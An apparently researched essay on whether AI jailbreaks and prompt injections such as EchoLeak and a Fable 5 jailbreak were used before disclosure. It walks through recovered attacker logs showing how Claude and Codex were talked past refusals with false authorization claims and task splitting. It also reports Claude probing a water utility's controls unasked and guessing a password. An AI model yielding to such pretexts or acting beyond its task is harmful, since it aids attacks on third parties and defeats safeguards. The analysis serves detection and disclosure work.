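Other accounts expressed this one word as claims of different strengths. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft as saying that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* reports it as saying that attackers did not access sensitive user data. Reddy and Gujral write that there was no evidence of exploitation, which would still be true if Microsoft had missed an attack. A yes-or-no field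 cannot show which of these Microsoft meant. Like the statements about Heartbleed, it also cannot show whether anyone had looked for attacks.

The CVE record has a similar field, which reads "Exploitation: none". According to Genevois Informatique, this entry appeared on June 11, half an hour after the description of the flaw. That is too soon for anyone outside Microsoft to have investigated, so the entry adds nothing to Microsoft's statement.

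### Records that could support the statement

An EchoLeak attack would have left traces in several places, and Microsoft's customers hold most of them.

| Record | Who holds it | How long it lasts | What a careful attacker can disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email with the instructions | The customer, in a mailbox on Microsoft's servers | Until the employee or a company rule deletes it | The wording and the sender |
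| The text of questions to Copilot and its answers | The customer, in the employee's mailbox | As long as company rules allow | The stolen details, by encoding them |
| The audit log of who used Copilot, when, and with which files | The customer, through Microsoft | 180 days under the standard setting | Little, since an innocent employee creates the entry |
| The outgoing web request | Microsoft, and sometimes the customer | Varies | The destination |

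The email is the most useful of these records because an attacker cannot easily recall it. But as with a jailbreak, the investigator has to search for the method rather than the researchers' wording.

The standard audit log keeps records for about six months. A search by Microsoft or a customer at the end of January 2025 would have reached back to early August 2024, but by June 11 a search would have reached back only to mid-December. Customers first learned of the flaw on June 11, when Microsoft told them they did not need to do anything. That was true of the fix, but it gave them no reason to check their mailboxes for earlier attacks before the records expired.

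The outgoing request is the weakest record for a customer. In EchoLeak, the data could leave through one of Microsoft's own services, so a company's firewall might have recorded only normal traffic with Microsoft. ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT, was even harder for customers to see. A planted email could make ChatGPT's research tool find private details in a Gmail inbox and send them out. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the request came from the provider's computers, so it could be absent from all of the customer's records.

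Microsoft could still have searched well by combining records to find Copilot answers that both drew on email from outside the company and contained an unusual web address. An attack needed such an answer, however the email was worded. Suppose, with invented figures, that Copilot gave a billion answers in the period, that 2% of them drew on outside email, and that one in 100,000 contained an unusual address for innocent reasons. If the two features are unrelated in innocent use, only about 200 harmless answers would have both. Staff could read those in a day or two, if customers allowed it.

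Microsoft's "No" comes without details of any search, so outsiders cannot tell how far it should lower their estimate.

### Planted instructions stay where others can find them

Usually only the user and the AI provider have a copy of a jailbreak prompt, so nobody else can search for it. A prompt injection has to be in something the victim's AI system will read, such as an email, a web page or a document. Other people store those, often for years, and can search them without the provider's help.

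The largest search of stored documents so far covered resumes. Some job applicants hide text in their resumes, such as white letters on a white background, to influence the software that screens them. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 resumes that the recruitment company hireEZ had collected over up to six and a half years. Their software compared the size and color of each piece of text with its background, then used a language model to judge whether any hidden text looked deliberate. It flagged 2,030 resumes, about 1%. The search took about 75 hours of computing and cost roughly $20.

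Over 90% of the flagged resumes contained no instructions, only hidden lists of skills and similar material. About 140 resumes, or 0.07% of the total, did contain instructions. Some of the flagged resumes date from 2019, before ChatGPT existed, when applicants were trying to fool older keyword software. An investigator therefore has to read the hidden text to tell whether it is a prompt injection.

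Because the resumes were stored, their dates show how the flagged share changed over time. In the older of the two collections, it stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues think that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that applicants later became warier of getting caught, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation. No comparable series exists for jailbreaks.

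General-purpose detectors did badly on the same material. In a test of 10,000 resumes, 100 of them with hidden text, one detector found seven of the 100 and another found five. A third found 87, but fewer than one in 100 of the resumes it flagged had hidden text, so it must have flagged more than 8,600 harmless ones. The successful method relied on the text being invisible to people, which is not true of a jailbreak typed into a chat window.

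Smaller finds have come from other kinds of documents, including 18 research manuscripts and a US court filing (Walsh, 2026, *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*).

### Searches of the public web

The nonprofit Common Crawl regularly publishes copies of billions of web pages, and several groups have searched them for planted instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) has the most detailed count. It searched for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions and added results from two services that index internet servers. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes repeated searches of the archive with a shorter list of phrases. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examined only headers, the technical information a site sends with each page, which browsers don't display. Common Crawl's *A Content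 Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers files that site owners write for AI systems.

| Search | Material | Planted instructions found | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, October 2025, plus the two services | 15,387 | 13 tried to steal data, 157 to run commands |
| Google | Monthly copies of 2–3 billion pages, up to February 2026 | No count published | No count published, but up 32% in three months |
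| Common Crawl | 584,107 files for AI systems, July 2026 | 4 | None |
| Andrews | 217 million page responses, September 2026 | 30 sites | 8 sites at most, since 22 were pranks |

The share of instructions that count as malicious depends on the definition. Attempts to steal data or run commands make up about 1% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found. Adding attempts to manipulate reputations, such as demands for a positive review, raises the share to about 11%. Their "offensive" category could include as much as two-thirds of the instructions, mostly because it counts instructions to produce gibberish. Many site owners plant those to annoy the companies that copy their pages.

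False alarms are a serious problem even in searches for planted instructions. Google found that most matches came from articles and teaching material about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues rejected about half of their 31,206 matches, mostly after checking them by hand. Six of the ten files that matched Common Crawl's strictest test were harmless, according to Search Engine Journal's *Some Sites Use llms.txt Like robots.txt, Common Crawl Finds*. People had planted the other four to make a point.

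Archives can also date the instructions. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of their Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained planted instructions at that time. When the team revisited the live pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in the visible part of the pages' code had disappeared, so an investigator who checked only the live web that month would have missed them.

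These searches are unlikely to catch a careful attacker. An attacker can evade a phrase list by avoiding the familiar phrases or writing in a language other than English. A site can also show its instructions only to AI systems and send a clean page to everyone else, including the archive's crawler. Google found few sophisticated attempts and little sign that attackers were using the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. This is mildly reassuring about EchoLeak, which was published in June of that year, but a web archive contains no private email.

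Finding an instruction also doesn't show that an AI system followed it. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the planted instructions on 13 models, which obeyed in 81 of 5,200 trials. In October 2026, Andrews found that three Claude models ignored planted test headers by default but obeyed them in seven of nine runs when the user had told them to follow the site's directions.

Occasionally the harm leaves a public record too. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported websites with hidden instructions telling AI agents to pay a small license fee in cryptocurrency. In Zscaler's own tests, four of 26 models paid. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes how Zscaler also checked the attacker's wallet, whose transactions are public, and found some payments but none for the amount the site requested. This is good evidence that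 no agent had paid that fee to that address, because a payment would have left a permanent entry. Outsiders have no comparable record to check "Exploited: No" against.

### The same answer in later cases

Microsoft has published several more data-leak flaws in Copilot since EchoLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) and *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) reproduce Microsoft's data on three of them, from October 2025, March 2026 and June 2026. All three are marked "Not Exploited", and none of the copies describes a search for attacks. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, which covers another flaw, states that customers don't need to take any action, much as the EchoLeak advisory did.

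The identical wording suggests that Microsoft fills in a standard form with no place to describe a search for attacks. Microsoft also says its assessment applies as of the original publication, so it may be out of date.

Copying can also introduce errors. STAR Labs describes the June 2026 flaw as missing authentication, while Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classifies it as command injection, the category Microsoft also used for EchoLeak. Microsoft may have revised its description after STAR Labs copied it. An investigator choosing comparison cases should check the vendor's record.

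### Who must report exploitation

Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report actively exploited flaws to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

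A flaw counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Stealing a company's files through a flaw like EchoLeak would fit that definition. The act covers products and the online services they need to work, so it probably applies to Copilot inside Outlook but not to a chatbot used only through a website.

Most jailbreaks probably fall outside the act. Its introductory text describes exploitation as a security breach affecting users or other people. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot on their own account to write scam emails has not broken into a victim's system, and a scam email is not a security breach. A lawyer could still argue that the jailbreak counts because the system belongs to the provider, which never permitted that use.

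California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Finding or using a jailbreak is not in itself such an incident, but it becomes one if it leads to harm from what the law calls a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as one way such harm could happen. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form, which is similar to asking whether a jailbreak added harm.

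New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It defines these incidents much as California's law does, so under both laws a jailbreak that contributed to a mass-casualty attack would probably qualify, but one used for fraud or routine hacking would not.

All these deadlines depend on what the company knows. None of the three laws requires a company to search stored conversations for earlier use of a newly reported jailbreak. A provider that has deleted the relevant conversations may never learn that it had something to disclose.

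## Attackers' own chat logs, and misuse found by providers

Outsiders sometimes find an attacker's conversations with a model before the provider does. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run commands on the user's computer, and they save a record of each session there. If an attacker leaves that computer open to the internet, or runs the tool on someone else's machine, investigators may recover the whole history of an attack, including the lies that got the model to help.

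### The breach of Mexican government agencies

In February 2026 the Israeli company Gambit Security announced that an attacker had used Claude to break into Mexican government networks. Its researchers were testing new ways to observe hackers online when they found publicly accessible evidence of recent attacks, including long conversations with Claude, according to Claims Journal (2026).

Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), a separate analysis of files from the attacker's server, dates the start of the intrusion to December 27, 2025. The intrusion continued until mid-February and reached nine agencies. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that the record contains 1,088 prompts, which led Claude to run 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. The attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related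 to 195 million taxpayer records.

Claude refused at first. The attacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find flaws, but also told Claude to delete logs and hide its command history. Claude replied that a genuine bounty hunter has no need to hide and should keep records. The attacker then stopped arguing and supplied a detailed playbook, which got past the refusals and stayed in force in later sessions. Getting past the refusals took 40 minutes, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, though Claude kept refusing some requests throughout the campaign.

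Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. In the statement as Claims Journal reports it, Anthropic does not mention detecting the activity before Gambit got in touch. OpenAI, whose models the attacker also used, said it had identified the attempts and that its tools had refused to comply. The recovered files at least partly contradict this, because the attacker used GPT-4.1 to write 2,597 reports on data stolen from 305 internal servers. OpenAI may have been referring to other requests.

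Two alleged victims disputed the account. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorized access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied a breach. Oasis Security's list of targets includes Mexico City, Michoacán and Tamaulipas but not Jalisco, so Jalisco's denial may be correct. Gambit also had a reason to seek attention, since it announced $61 million in funding with the research. Other companies' work on the files makes it unlikely that Gambit made up the account, but all of them relied on the attacker's own records. Those records include reports written by a model, and these may overstate the model's successes.

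The logs are strong evidence of malicious use but don't establish how much harm Claude added. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, covers the part of the campaign aimed at a water utility in Monterrey. Dragos examined more than 350 files, mostly scripts written by AI. Claude identified a system linked to the utility's industrial controls without being asked to look for one, then tried to guess its password. It failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the controls by another route. Dragos concluded that the techniques were already public and that AI cut days or weeks of work to hours. Gambit estimated that Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote hacking activity, but that share doesn't measure what the attacker could have done alone.

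### Prompt histories that hackers left exposed

In August 2026, Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of many such records. It draws on prompt histories from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini and Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The hackers had exposed these histories online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. Talos calls the collection significant but gives only details of individual cases, not a total.

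| Operator | What Talos recovered | Claim made to the model | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs | Conversations about a tool for flooding websites with traffic | Testing the protection of a home network | The model built the basic tool and objected only later |
| A bulk emailer | Five sessions | The recipients were former users of the emailer's own site | The model called the plan close to phishing, then changed its assessment |
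| A Portuguese-speaking security tester, possibly legitimate | 64 sessions | "It's my own site" | The model refused some attacks and carried out others |
| A Chinese speaker interested in surveillance cameras | Two sessions with more than 4,200 actions by the AI | Taking part in a hacking contest | The model found a way to watch recordings without an account |
| A Spanish speaker targeting cryptocurrency apps | Conversations and instructions for an AI agent | Security testing | The model objected, and the operator switched to an uncensored one |

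The techniques Talos found for tricking the models were unsophisticated. Most of the time the operator claimed to have permission, and the model complied without checking. Some operators divided a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, and others saved a general statement of authorization that applied to every later session.

Models sometimes demanded proof of permission, especially from novices who made vague requests, and one cited the US law against unauthorized computer access. Talos reports that false claims of permission often worked but gives no count, so the success rate can't be calculated. People who gave up after a refusal also had less to leave behind than those who succeeded and kept working, so the logs may overrepresent successes.

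The records were also incomplete. Talos recovered instructions written for the AI and the resulting tools, but no conversation, from a French-speaking operator who collected passwords and other secrets from 54 targets. It found conversations on a server behind a cryptocurrency-mining scheme, but none directly connected AI with the mining software. An AI tool on a criminal's machine therefore does not prove that the AI helped with the crime.

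Unlike a provider's records, logs from an attacker's machine can cover several companies' models, and even a model that runs without any provider. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, each had records of only part of the Mexican attacker's work.

### Ten warnings in more than a thousand sessions

A case from the first half of 2026 allows a rough check on how well a model's warnings reveal an attacker. A server owner discovered an intruder, downloaded their files and gave them to the malware researchers at OALABS. The intruder had been running Claude and Codex on the server. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 recovered sessions and evidence of at least 14 breached companies.

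Claude recorded nine policy violations in those sessions and Codex recorded one. A provider that searched only its past warnings would have seen at most about 1% of the sessions. Grouping the warnings by user would help, since ten from one person might stand out, but the attacker was using a copy of Claude stolen from a software developer and kept other stolen copies in archives. Honest users also trigger warnings, as OALABS did several times by building a program to read the logs.

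The attacker described everything as an authorized security exercise. When a warning appeared, the attacker could usually get past it by softening the wording and emphasizing the exercise more. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that most of the warnings came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data, which an authorized tester would have little reason to ask. Searching past conversations for such requests would be more useful than searching for claims of authorization, which thousands of security professionals make truthfully every day.

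### Cases found in other ways

Microsoft noticed misuse by the group it calls Storm-2139 through stolen keys, the password-like codes that let software use a paid service. In July 2024 it discovered that outsiders were using its customers' keys to generate prohibited images. It sued ten unidentified people in December, and the case became public when the court unsealed the papers in January 2025. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members wrote tools to get past the safeguards, others resold access, and the buyers made the images, many of which were fake sexual pictures of celebrities.

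Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) puts the number of harmful images in the thousands. It also describes three users who gained access illegally but did not appear to make anything that broke Microsoft's content rules, so use of a criminal service is weak evidence of what a particular customer did with it.

Disclosure produced evidence in this case. After Microsoft seized a website the group relied on, members began blaming one another and writing to Microsoft's lawyers. One message described a service with more than 3,500 users, though the sender may have exaggerated to get a rival into trouble. Microsoft would have been unlikely to hear from group members while the case was secret.

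Anthropic detected a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group through its own monitoring in mid-September 2025 and reported the campaign in November. The group had used Claude to try to hack about 30 organizations and succeeded in a few cases. According to Check Point Research, independent researchers disputed the report because it included no technical traces that others could look for on their own networks. The Mexican case was easier to believe because outsiders had the files.

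In a later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state groups, profit-seeking criminals, commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions. One operation, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and warns that they are not typical, so they cannot show what share of misusers are spies or criminals.

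In May 2026 Google reported a zero-day exploit built with AI help. A finished exploit does not contain the conversation that produced it, so even if investigators can date an attack, the misuse of the model may have begun earlier, at an unknown time. Google Cloud also describes a hacking group that asked Gemini to act as a security expert while the group looked for flaws in internet routers, a pretext much like the one Talos found.

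Reports about Boko Haram are based on testimony instead of files. In interviews, former members described the use of chatbots, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the group trains its members in jailbreaking. If so, the number of people who found a technique is a poor guide to how many could use it. Interviews can uncover use that left no accessible record, but former members may struggle to say when it happened.

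### Stolen accounts hide the real user

Storm-2139 and the OALABS attacker both used other people's accounts. To the provider, such misuse looks like legitimate customer activity. A thief can also connect a stolen key to a proxy, a program that passes many people's requests through one account, so thousands of users look like a single customer.

Customers may have no record of the conversations to search. Amazon's Bedrock service, which rents out models from Anthropic and other companies, lets customers choose whether to save prompts and answers. *When AI Gets Hijacked*, by the security company Permiso, describes thefts of Bedrock access that Permiso investigated from February 2024 onward. None of the affected clients had turned on this logging, so Permiso knew that strangers had used the models but not what for.

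Permiso therefore set up a decoy account with logging turned on. On June 25, 2024, it posted a working key on the code-sharing site GitHub, imitating its clients' mistake. Strangers tried the key within minutes. Amazon's automatic checks spotted the exposed key that day and sent a warning, which Permiso left unanswered to keep the experiment going. On August 5 one user's traffic suddenly rose. Amazon blocked the account's access to the models about 35 hours later, 42 days after the first misuse.

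Over two days the decoy recorded more than 75,000 successful requests. Nearly all came from a service that offered sexual role-play with AI characters, and a small percentage involved the sexual exploitation of children. The service used common jailbreaks. Permiso searched for their wording and found communities that shared them openly. Anthropic confirmed in September that it knew about the techniques and was working on fixes. The recorded requests are direct evidence that people were using known jailbreaks on a large scale, which forum posts alone could not provide.

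A decoy account that logs prompts can miss attackers, because the most popular proxy program for stolen keys checks whether an account saves prompts and, by default, avoids those that do. Microsoft's complaint links versions of this program to several members of Storm-2139, so a logged decoy would probably have missed at least some of their traffic. The 42 days may also overstate how long a typical theft lasts, because a real customer might have canceled the key after Amazon's first warning, though one who never read the warning would have been exposed for as long as Permiso was.

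Randomly sampling accounts is a poor way for a provider to look for a jailbreak's earlier use when attackers use stolen accounts. The OALABS logs mixed the developer's harmless website projects with the intruder's attacks, so a reviewer who read a few conversations could easily have seen only the website work and cleared the account. In another theft, Anthropic found that an attacker used one company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

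### How long misuse stayed out of public view

The cases with usable dates took between about two months and more than seven months to become public. Check Point Research describes one of them, Bissa Scanner, a program for breaking into websites on a large scale. Its operators had used Claude to maintain and improve it, and researchers found it through an exposed server.

| Case | First known misuse | Who noticed, and how | Public disclosure | Delay |
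|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts of Bedrock access | February 20, 2024 | Permiso, while investigating a client's exposed key | October 2024 at the earliest | Over 7 months |
| Storm-2139 | July 2024 or earlier | Microsoft, through misuse of customers' keys | January 2025 | About 6 months |
| Suspected Chinese espionage | Mid-September 2025 or earlier | Anthropic, through its monitoring | November 2025 | About 2 months |
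| Bissa Scanner | September 2025 | Researchers, through an exposed server | April 2026 | About 7 months |
| Mexican government | December 27, 2025 | Gambit, through exposed conversations | February 24, 2026 | 59 days |
| OALABS intruder | February 2, 2026 | A server owner, who discovered the break-in | By June 17, 2026 | About 4½ months |

Each delay is the time it took someone to notice the misuse plus the time it then took to tell the public. Microsoft knew about the stolen keys for roughly half a year before the case became public. An outsider looking for evidence during those months would probably have found none.

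All six delays are longer than 30 days. If Anthropic had deleted conversations after 30 days and begun its search on the day of Gambit's announcement, its records of the Mexican campaign would have gone back only to January 25. The first four weeks would have been missing, including the exchange, preserved in the attacker's own files, in which the attacker first got past Claude's refusals.

### The attackers who do not appear

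Every operation that Check Point Research reviewed was discovered through the attackers' mistakes or a provider's monitoring, not through the victims' defenses. In an extreme case, the OALABS intruder asked Claude to edit a resume that included the intruder's full name. An attacker who used a private computer, encrypted the files and kept requests unremarkable would not have appeared in any of these studies. The known cases are therefore a minimum. They also overrepresent beginners, who make more mistakes, and large campaigns, which give more chances for discovery.

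A related problem is that the listed delays are probably too short, because misuse that takes years to discover cannot be on the list yet. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten campaigns began in the same month and would come to light after 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 months. Their average delay would be 11 months, but an investigator who looked after ten months would know of only five, with an average delay of six months.

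The starting dates are uncertain as well. The OALABS intruder had other stolen copies of Claude, which suggests they were already in the habit of hijacking such tools and may have started before February 2. For Storm-2139 and the espionage campaign, the table has only the date when the provider noticed the misuse, which may have started well before.

A provider could estimate its detection power by checking how many of the campaigns uncovered by outsiders involved accounts its systems had already flagged. If they had flagged accounts in four of ten campaigns, its detection power for such campaigns would be roughly 40%. As with capture-recapture, the estimate would be too high for careful attackers, whom both the provider and outsiders tend to miss.

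### When a simple lie is enough

Most of the attackers in these cases did not need a new technique, which complicates the search for earlier use of a newly reported jailbreak. The Bissa Scanner operators apparently needed no jailbreak at all, since the recovered evidence contained none.

Suppose that before a researcher reports a complicated jailbreak, 20 groups are using the model for criminal hacking. Nineteen get its help by falsely claiming they have permission to hack their targets, and one uses something like the reported technique. An investigator who searches stored conversations for harmful answers may find all 20 groups and wrongly blame the reported jailbreak for all the misuse. Searching only for the technique would find one group and make criminal use of the model look rare. The investigator needs both searches and should report misuse of the model separately from prior exploitation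 of the jailbreak.

Easier methods should also lower the estimated chance that a particular jailbreak was exploited before disclosure. If simple lies work so well that people who know the jailbreak are half as likely to use it, the 12% chance in the earlier hypothetical example falls to 6%. The chance of added harm falls further, because a criminal who did use the jailbreak could probably have got the same help by lying.

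This reasoning applies best to hacking and fraud, which make up most of the recovered logs. A false claim of permission is less likely to work for heavily protected subjects such as biological weapons, so someone who wants help with them has more reason to look for a complicated jailbreak.

It also applies best to older models. The OALABS intruder used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OALABS considered at least one generation behind the leading models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its more heavily protected Fable and Mythos models through August 2026, but Fable 5 had been out for less than three months by then, and most of the dated cases took longer than that to become public. Some attackers may also have stayed with older models that already did what they wanted, and would need a jailbreak of the newest model only for attacks that the older ones could not carry out.

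## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: three days between release and shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and switched it off that Friday night, after the US government learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic had stored the conversations from those days, so it could have searched them for earlier uses of the jailbreak. After the government relented, Anthropic published two posts about the model's safeguards, and neither reports such a search.

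### From release to return

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a few trusted organizations could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 was open to everyone, but its classifiers sent suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users were notified when this happened. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to flag some harmless requests as well. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

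| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models. |
| Shortly afterward | The jailbreaker Pliny claims on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. |
| June 10 | A member of the dark-web forum ReHub claims to have bypassed its restrictions. |
| June 11 | In the evening, Amazon calls US officials about a jailbreak its researchers have found. |
| June 12 | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic cuts off all users. |
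| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both models. |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with an additional classifier. |

Pliny published screenshots of answers on subjects such as hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Opus 4.8 may have written some of them, since it answers the requests that the classifiers block. An outsider can't easily tell from a screenshot which model wrote an answer, but Anthropic's records should show it.

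According to ZeroFox, the ReHub member shared a demonstration, the complete jailbreak file and explanatory notes. By June 16, ZeroFox had found no offers of a Fable 5 jailbreak on Telegram, where sellers were advertising jailbreaks for older Claude models. Anthropic could have searched its records for the shared file's text and the accounts that used it. But both claims described methods different from Amazon's, so neither is evidence that anyone had misused the jailbreak that led to the shutdown.

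Kahn's *'Fix this code'* (2026) reports that it is unclear when Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, first told the company privately of the problem. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. CNAS mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model too. If those researchers worked independently, several teams got past the safeguards within three days of release, but if their companies were only passing on Amazon's findings, the calls are not evidence that anyone else found the problem.

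The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

### The dispute over severity

Amazon's researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, which took several manual steps. Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to read Amazon's report, gives this account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Kahn points out that a repair reveals where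 the flaw was, so an attacker could make the same request to look for a way into someone else's software.

The administration treated the jailbreak as a threat to national security and said it came from a "highly credible trusted partner". One official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because none had reached the level of Mythos. On this view, the danger was what else a user might reach after getting past Fable 5's safeguards. A person familiar with the government's thinking also criticized Anthropic for dismissing the finding as isolated when it could have fixed the problem or paused access. None of the reasons officials gave Axios involved an actual attack.

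Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said it had revealed a few minor flaws, all already known. Anthropic later disclosed that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports that it gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and that all eight produced the same demonstration.

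That test is good evidence that the jailbreak added little for the flaws in Amazon's report. It's weaker evidence about what the jailbreak could have done with harder flaws, because other models are likely to find known and planted ones. A more direct test would ask Fable 5 to repair code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, and check whether it exposed them. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe such a test.

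Moussouris sided with Anthropic, arguing that finding, fixing and testing flaws is the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders, and that Amazon's researchers had not bypassed a safeguard. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls because other models could already do similar work. Moussouris acknowledges that the other signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is useful evidence about what other models can do, but not about what Amazon found.

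Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. The first prediction was too pessimistic, at least for the reported technique, which Anthropic's new classifier blocks in more than 99% of cases. She was right about the second, since the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the export controls.

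### What is known about prior exploitation

People could have used the jailbreak on Fable 5 only between June 9 and about 10 p.m. on June 12, a window of less than four days. Anthropic described the technique in general terms in its statement on the 12th, just as the model went offline.

Other people almost certainly made the same kind of request in that time, because programmers routinely ask models to repair code. Most would not have known that it was a jailbreak. The first two of the four questions, whether anyone else knew the technique and whether anyone used it, therefore matter little here. It is still uncertain whether any of those users was malicious. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, even a malicious user would have gained little from flaws like those in the report.

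A skilled attacker might have found something worse in the same few days. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours that worked in single exchanges, and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. Anthropic maintained on June 12 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if the institute's method worked only for a limited range of requests.

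In the week of the launch, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence of anyone getting past its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Anthropic did this retrospective review in response to Pliny's claim, and did not say how many conversations it covered or how likely it was to detect misuse if there was any. A search for dangerous content could also have missed uses of Amazon's technique, because Anthropic regards the technique's output as routine defensive work.

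Anthropic said on June 12 that nobody had told it of a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result. This covers only the reports Anthropic had received, and a criminal who had used a jailbreak would not have reported it. Anthropic's June 30 post covers Amazon's report and the new classifier, and a July post describes the safeguards in more detail and proposes a severity scale.

The broadest later statement, mentioned in the previous section, is that Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models through August 2026. But it covers hacking in general, and might not count someone who used Fable 5 only to find a flaw and then attacked with other tools. Around the launch of Fable 5.1, the company also said it had "seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse of AI models", according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*,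 but this refers to attempts, and to AI models in general.

The shutdown made one part of a search easier, because there were no copycats like those that followed the disclosure of the flaws in Symantec's records. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks and came back with the new classifier, so nobody who read about Amazon's technique could then use it on the model. Any use in the stored conversations came from people who had found the technique themselves or heard of it privately.

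### Why the request is hard to recognize

In its July post, Anthropic lists debugging and fixing simple or already identified flaws among the uses its classifiers should allow. An attacker targeting a company's software and an employee who maintains it can paste in the same file and ask for the same repair. The attacker then carries out the attack on another computer, where Anthropic has no record of it.

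An investigator would have to rely on the surrounding conversation. One clue is a refused security review followed by a request to repair the same code. Others are code that doesn't seem to belong to the user, requests to repair many unrelated programs in a short time, and a sudden interest in proving that a flaw can be exploited. Each can have an innocent explanation. An honest programmer whose request fails will probably reword it, volunteers often repair open-source code they didn't write, and security firms check many clients' programs.

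Refusals alone would narrow the search very little. If safeguards triggered in 4% of 50 million conversations, 2 million conversations would contain a blocked request. Automated jailbreak searches are easier to spot than a person who rewords a request once, because they usually leave many blocked requests from the same source.

### Correcting a count for false alarms

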